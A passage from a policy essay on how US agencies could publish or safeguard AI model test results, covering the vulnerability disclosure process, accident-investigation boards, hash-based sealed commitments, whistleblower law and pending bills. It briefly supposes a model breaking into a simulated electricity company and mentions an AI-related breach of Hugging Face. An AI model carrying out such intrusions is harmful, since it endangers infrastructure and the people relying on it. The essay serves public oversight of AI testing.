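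The government still publishes few results. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, 10 of which had come before the board in earlier years. The government has previously said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If that held in 2023, it kept at most about four secret, but the appendix omits the number kept, so readers cannot rule out a much larger one. It also omits how many of the disclosed flaws were repaired, because the agencies do not collect that information.

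The law requires such an appendix for every year from 2018. By early 2025 only the 2023 edition was available, and it became public because Senator Ron Wyden posted it. His office told Zero Day that the public still could not see how often agencies that attack networks outvote agencies that defend them. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, doubts that the board can measure the risks it weighs, since even software makers struggle to learn where their code ends up.

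The duty to report is the only part of the process set in law. The president can change the rest after notifying the intelligence committees, and Jason Healey, a former official at the cyber defence agency CISA, told Zero Day that he could imagine the default switching to secrecy. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that the coming surge in flaws found by AI requires changes to the process. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse already passes some of those flaws to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

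This process would be useful for AI test results because someone has to argue for the public, which no one has to do when an official classifies a finding. If a model like the invented Larch had broken into a simulated electricity company, the Energy Department could argue for warning real electricity companies and force a vote if the NSA disagreed. Because AI models become outdated so quickly, the board would need to reconsider withheld findings every few months instead of every year. It would also need to publish how many findings it withheld and include a member from outside the national security agencies. A broad exemption for nondisclosure agreements would defeat the purpose, since the voluntary framework attaches nondisclosure terms to early access.

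### Boards that investigate and publish

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aircraft accidents in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads and water. It cannot fine or regulate anyone. It publishes evidence, a probable cause and recommendations. The Transportation Department must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days. Congress separated the board from the department in 1974 because investigators often have to judge the department's regulators.

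On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Six weeks later the National Transportation Safety Board published a preliminary report that used Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) records to identify 85 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come dangerously close near the same airport. The board urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever certain runways were in use, and the Transportation Secretary quickly agreed. The FAA had held evidence of the danger without acting on it, and an independent body with access to that evidence made it public, even though a military aircraft was involved.

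The law forbids the board from releasing cockpit voice recordings but requires it to publish the relevant parts of the transcript. An AI board could similarly publish what a model achieved and withhold the commands it typed.

In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a similar body for computer attacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It sat within the Department of Homeland Security and included both officials and private experts. Its third report, in April 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had left an inaccurate public explanation of the attack in place for months after admitting the error to the board, and had corrected it only after repeated questioning. Companies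 also publish their own accounts of AI incidents, and a similar board could check them.

The board was weaker than the NTSB. It could not compel companies to give evidence, and its members had other jobs, some at competitors of the companies under review. Most importantly, no statute established it. In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, which ended the board's investigation of a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies before it was finished.

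A statute offers better but incomplete protection. The law lets the president remove NTSB members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet Trump dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission makes such limits harder to defend, although the NTSB, like the privacy board PCLOB, can argue that it only investigates and advises. A board that has lost members still has a legal duty to investigate, and people notice when no report follows a crash.

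For AI, a board could investigate incidents such as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and ask whether the government had tested the model beforehand and what it had concluded. Nobody does this at present. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that House members formed in November 2026 plans to assess the causes of incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but a caucus is a voluntary group of legislators and cannot issue subpoenas. Investigators with clearances, subpoena power and a publication deadline could show whether a classified test had missed the danger, though only after the damage had occurred.

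### Sealed commitments

An agency that cannot yet publish a report can still make any later change to it detectable. The method uses a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to construct two files with the same string.

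The agency would follow these steps:

1. When a test ends, staff save the finished report as a file and generate a long random value.
2. They join the two and run the result through the hash function.
3. They publish the resulting string that day, with the date and a serial number, somewhere the agency cannot later edit, such as a printed newspaper.
4. They store the report and the random value securely.
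5. When secrecy is no longer necessary, they publish both, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the strings.

If R is the report, r the random value and H the hash function, the published string is:

c = H(r, R)

The random value prevents outsiders from guessing the file's contents. Suppose the sealed file contained only the line "Larch completed 27 of 40 tasks". There are 41 possible scores, so an outsider could hash all 41 versions in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. With an unknown random value of 256 bits, there would be far too many combinations to try.

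Staff could hash each part of the report together with its own random value, then publish a hash of the list of results. A single hash of the whole report would be awkward because a redacted version would not match it. Once the software makers had repaired the flaws used in the test, the agency could release the score, the decision and the dissent while keeping other parts sealed. From the sealed parts, outsiders would need only the hashes to check that the released parts belonged to the original.

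The choice of hash function matters because of NIST's experience with the Dual_EC standard. The NSA designed SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions. Cryptographers have studied it for more than 20 years without finding a practical weakness, but sceptics should not have to rely on a function designed by the agency making the promise. SHA-3 would avoid this objection because its European designers won NIST's open competition.

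A matching string proves that the report existed in that form when the agency published the commitment, but not that the report is true. In 1610 Galileo sent other astronomers a scrambled line of letters, and later revealed that it stood for a Latin sentence saying that he had observed Saturn, the highest planet, to be triple. The letters helped to establish when he had seen something odd about the planet, but his claim was wrong because he had mistaken its rings for two other bodies.

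A match also does not prove that the record is complete. An agency could seal one report calling a model dangerous and another calling it safe, then open whichever suited it. It could also refuse to open anything, or leave a test out of the system altogether. Numbering the commitments, allowing one per test and fixing the opening date in advance would expose some of these abuses. A cleared inspector, unlike an outsider, could compare the sealed report with the testers' working files.

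Publishing these strings carries a small security risk. Each new string reveals that a report exists, and if one appears the week before a famous model's launch, people will likely guess that the report is about that model. The agency could avoid this by publishing a string every Friday, sealing a blank page when it had no report, but outsiders could then no longer count the reports. A leaker who obtained both the file and the random value could also prove that the document was genuine. Officials might dislike that, but it would help readers of leaks, who now have to take the leaker's word for it.

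Security researchers publish such hashes to prove when they found a flaw without having to describe it before it is safe. No government testing agency is known to have done this for AI models. When the White House stopped CAISI from publishing in June 2026, CAISI could have started releasing hashes of its assessments without disclosing their contents. An administration could stop CAISI from publishing hashes just as easily, but if CAISI had been releasing one every week, everyone would see when it stopped.

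### Protection for insiders

An engineer may know that a company gave the government a weakened copy of its model, and a government tester may know that an official ignored a result. American law protects them differently.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid retaliation against employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a House version. Workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. Those who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not decide in time, sue for reinstatement and double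 back pay. Employment contracts could not waive these rights. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill. California's law on frontier models already protects some safety staff at large developers.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal employees, including CAISI's. They can tell a reporter about a substantial danger to public safety if the information is not classified and no statute specifically forbids the disclosure. The Supreme Court interpreted the exception for disclosures forbidden by statute narrowly in 2015. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, had told a journalist that the government planned to take marshals off overnight flights soon after it had warned of a hijacking plot. The agency fired him for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The court ruled for MacLean because those rules were regulations and no statute had itself prohibited the disclosure.

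A CAISI tester who revealed an unclassified assessment that officials had refused to publish might have legal protection if the assessment described a serious danger. The disclosure could still violate the law against revealing trade secrets, and most people couldn't keep a lawsuit going for the years it would take. If the assessment were classified, the tester would lose this protection for speaking to the press and could safely go only to an inspector general or another approved recipient.

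The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 excludes NSA employees. They can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting intelligence director did not forward it on time. The committees learned of the complaint from a letter the inspector general sent them. The administration released the complaint after weeks of public pressure, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

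These channels inform overseers rather than the public, but they are almost the only mechanism that could reveal a test that an agency deliberately omitted from its counts and sealed reports.

### Bills on CAISI and publication

CAISI has no statute of its own, so Congress would have to pass one to give it a duty that the White House couldn't suspend. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would allow CAISI up to $20 million a year. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the office out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own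 agency within the department.

It is one piece of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June. The draft would have authorised $100 million for CAISI. The sponsors split it into 11 bills so that eight committees would not all have to approve the same text. By mid-September, the bills assigned to the Science Committee had cleared it, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte said then that a combined bill could be ready for a vote in December.

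The FRONTIER Act, which would set safety rules for the most capable models, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security who could license private auditors, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would have to publish information about their models and report safety incidents. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules.

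The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would make the NSA's review compulsory by requiring developers to give the agency access to covered models before release. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber threats, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Companies could no longer decline the test, which is the first step toward a finding. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government.

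As Transformer, Saxena, WLRN and MeriTalk describe them, none of these bills would require the government to publish its own test findings. Most of the disclosure requirements apply to companies. Gottheimer's bill could increase the number of classified results without making any more of them public. Putting CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish, but unless the statute said otherwise, an official could still tell it to publish nothing.

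Congress already requires the National Taxpayer Advocate, who works inside the IRS, to report to it twice a year, and bars the IRS, the Treasury and the White House budget office from reviewing those reports first. A similar clause could require CAISI to publish an unclassified summary within, say, 60 days of finishing each evaluation, and to list what it had left out. This would be more durable than protecting CAISI's director from dismissal, because it would bind whoever held the post. Courts can order an agency to take a specific action that a statute requires by a specific date, and the Supreme Court held in 1998 that voters could sue when denied information that a law entitled them to see. Presidents might still object that such a law intruded on their control of the executive branch.

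The annual defence authorisation act is the most likely vehicle, since Congress passes one almost every year. The duty to publish figures on software flaws became law through one of these acts. The 2027 version had passed the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Senator Tim Kaine said in November that negotiators would probably finish it together with the defence spending bill (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). The late push on AI in the negotiations was about exports of advanced chips to China.

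After the November 2026 midterms, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and their committee chairs will gain subpoena power. In January they could demand the unpublished framework or CAISI's withheld assessments without passing a law. Some Democrats have also discussed creating a select panel or joint committee on AI, which could oversee both the NSA and CAISI, as no committee does now. Incoming chairs are reportedly lobbying against the idea to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. In October Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

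A new statute would still need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. A veto would be less likely if the publication duty were attached to a defence bill that the President wants.

### The objection that more process would slow the tests

Officials and companies can object that these measures would take testers away from testing. CAISI is a small office, and its review of a model lasts at most 30 days, so a week spent arguing with lawyers about a public summary would leave a tester much less time to look for vulnerabilities.

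The mechanisms differ greatly in how much staff time they take. Sealing a report takes minutes, and an agency that keeps proper records can count its tests in an afternoon. Public summaries take longer. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and if each summary had taken one person five working days, the whole set would have taken about one person's working year. That is a noticeable but manageable amount of work, and Congress could fund it. None of the work has to delay a release, since an agency can write its summary afterwards, and only an urgent warning has to come out sooner.

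Deadlines can limit delays. The steps for software flaws take 13 business days, not counting a vote, which would fit inside the 30-day review. Gottheimer's bill would let a developer release its model if the government missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension. This would protect companies from a slow agency, but an understaffed agency might allow the release of a dangerous model by default.

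The second worry is that companies, which lend their models voluntarily, will stay away if testers publish results that might embarrass them. British experience suggests this fear is exaggerated. UK AISI publishes unflattering results about named American models, and developers have continued to give it access, apart from an interruption in September 2026 that reportedly came from a White House request. But the institute depends on developers' goodwill and chooses what to publish, so its experience does not show how companies would respond to a law that made it publish everything.

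Lawyers cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's final reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but they can use the facts its investigators gather. Manufacturers therefore have less to lose by helping with an investigation. Congress could protect AI assessments in the same way, but this would make it harder for people to sue a developer over a danger the government had found. Making the review compulsory would prevent companies from opting out, though they would probably become less forthcoming about anything the law did not specifically require them to disclose.

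### Where each mechanism helps

The mechanisms repair different steps between a test and the public:

| Mechanism | Step it mainly repairs | Security cost | Can outsiders check compliance? | Can the executive end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly counts | Citizens' judgement | Low, with ranges for small numbers | They can see a missing report but cannot recount | Yes, unless a statute requires them |
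| Two-part reports | Classification marking | Low if the annex holds the methods | No; only cleared readers can compare the parts | Yes, unless a statute requires them |
| Presumption of disclosure | Decision on release | Moderate, since a board can misjudge | Only if it publishes totals | Yes, apart from the duty to report |
| Investigating board | Outside scrutiny | Moderate, since more people see secrets | Yes, for incidents that are already public | An order, yes; a statute, no, but a president may dismiss members |
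| Sealed commitments | Decision on release, by preventing later changes | Very low | Yes for alterations, no for truth or omissions | Yes, but visibly if the schedule is regular |
| Whistleblower protection | The test and outside scrutiny | Low inside cleared channels | Rarely | No, but a president can remove the people who receive reports |
| Legal duty to publish | Decision on release | Depends on the exceptions | Yes, and they may be able to sue | No, though officials can delay |

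Combining these mechanisms would cover some of the gaps. If the yearly count listed 12 assessments and the agency had sealed 11, anyone could ask about the missing one. When the agency opened those 11, an investigator could compare them with how the models had behaved since their release. Neither check would catch a poor test of a model that never caused trouble. Somebody outside the agency would have to repeat the test, which an agency can arrange in secret by giving the model and the tasks to a second team with clearances.
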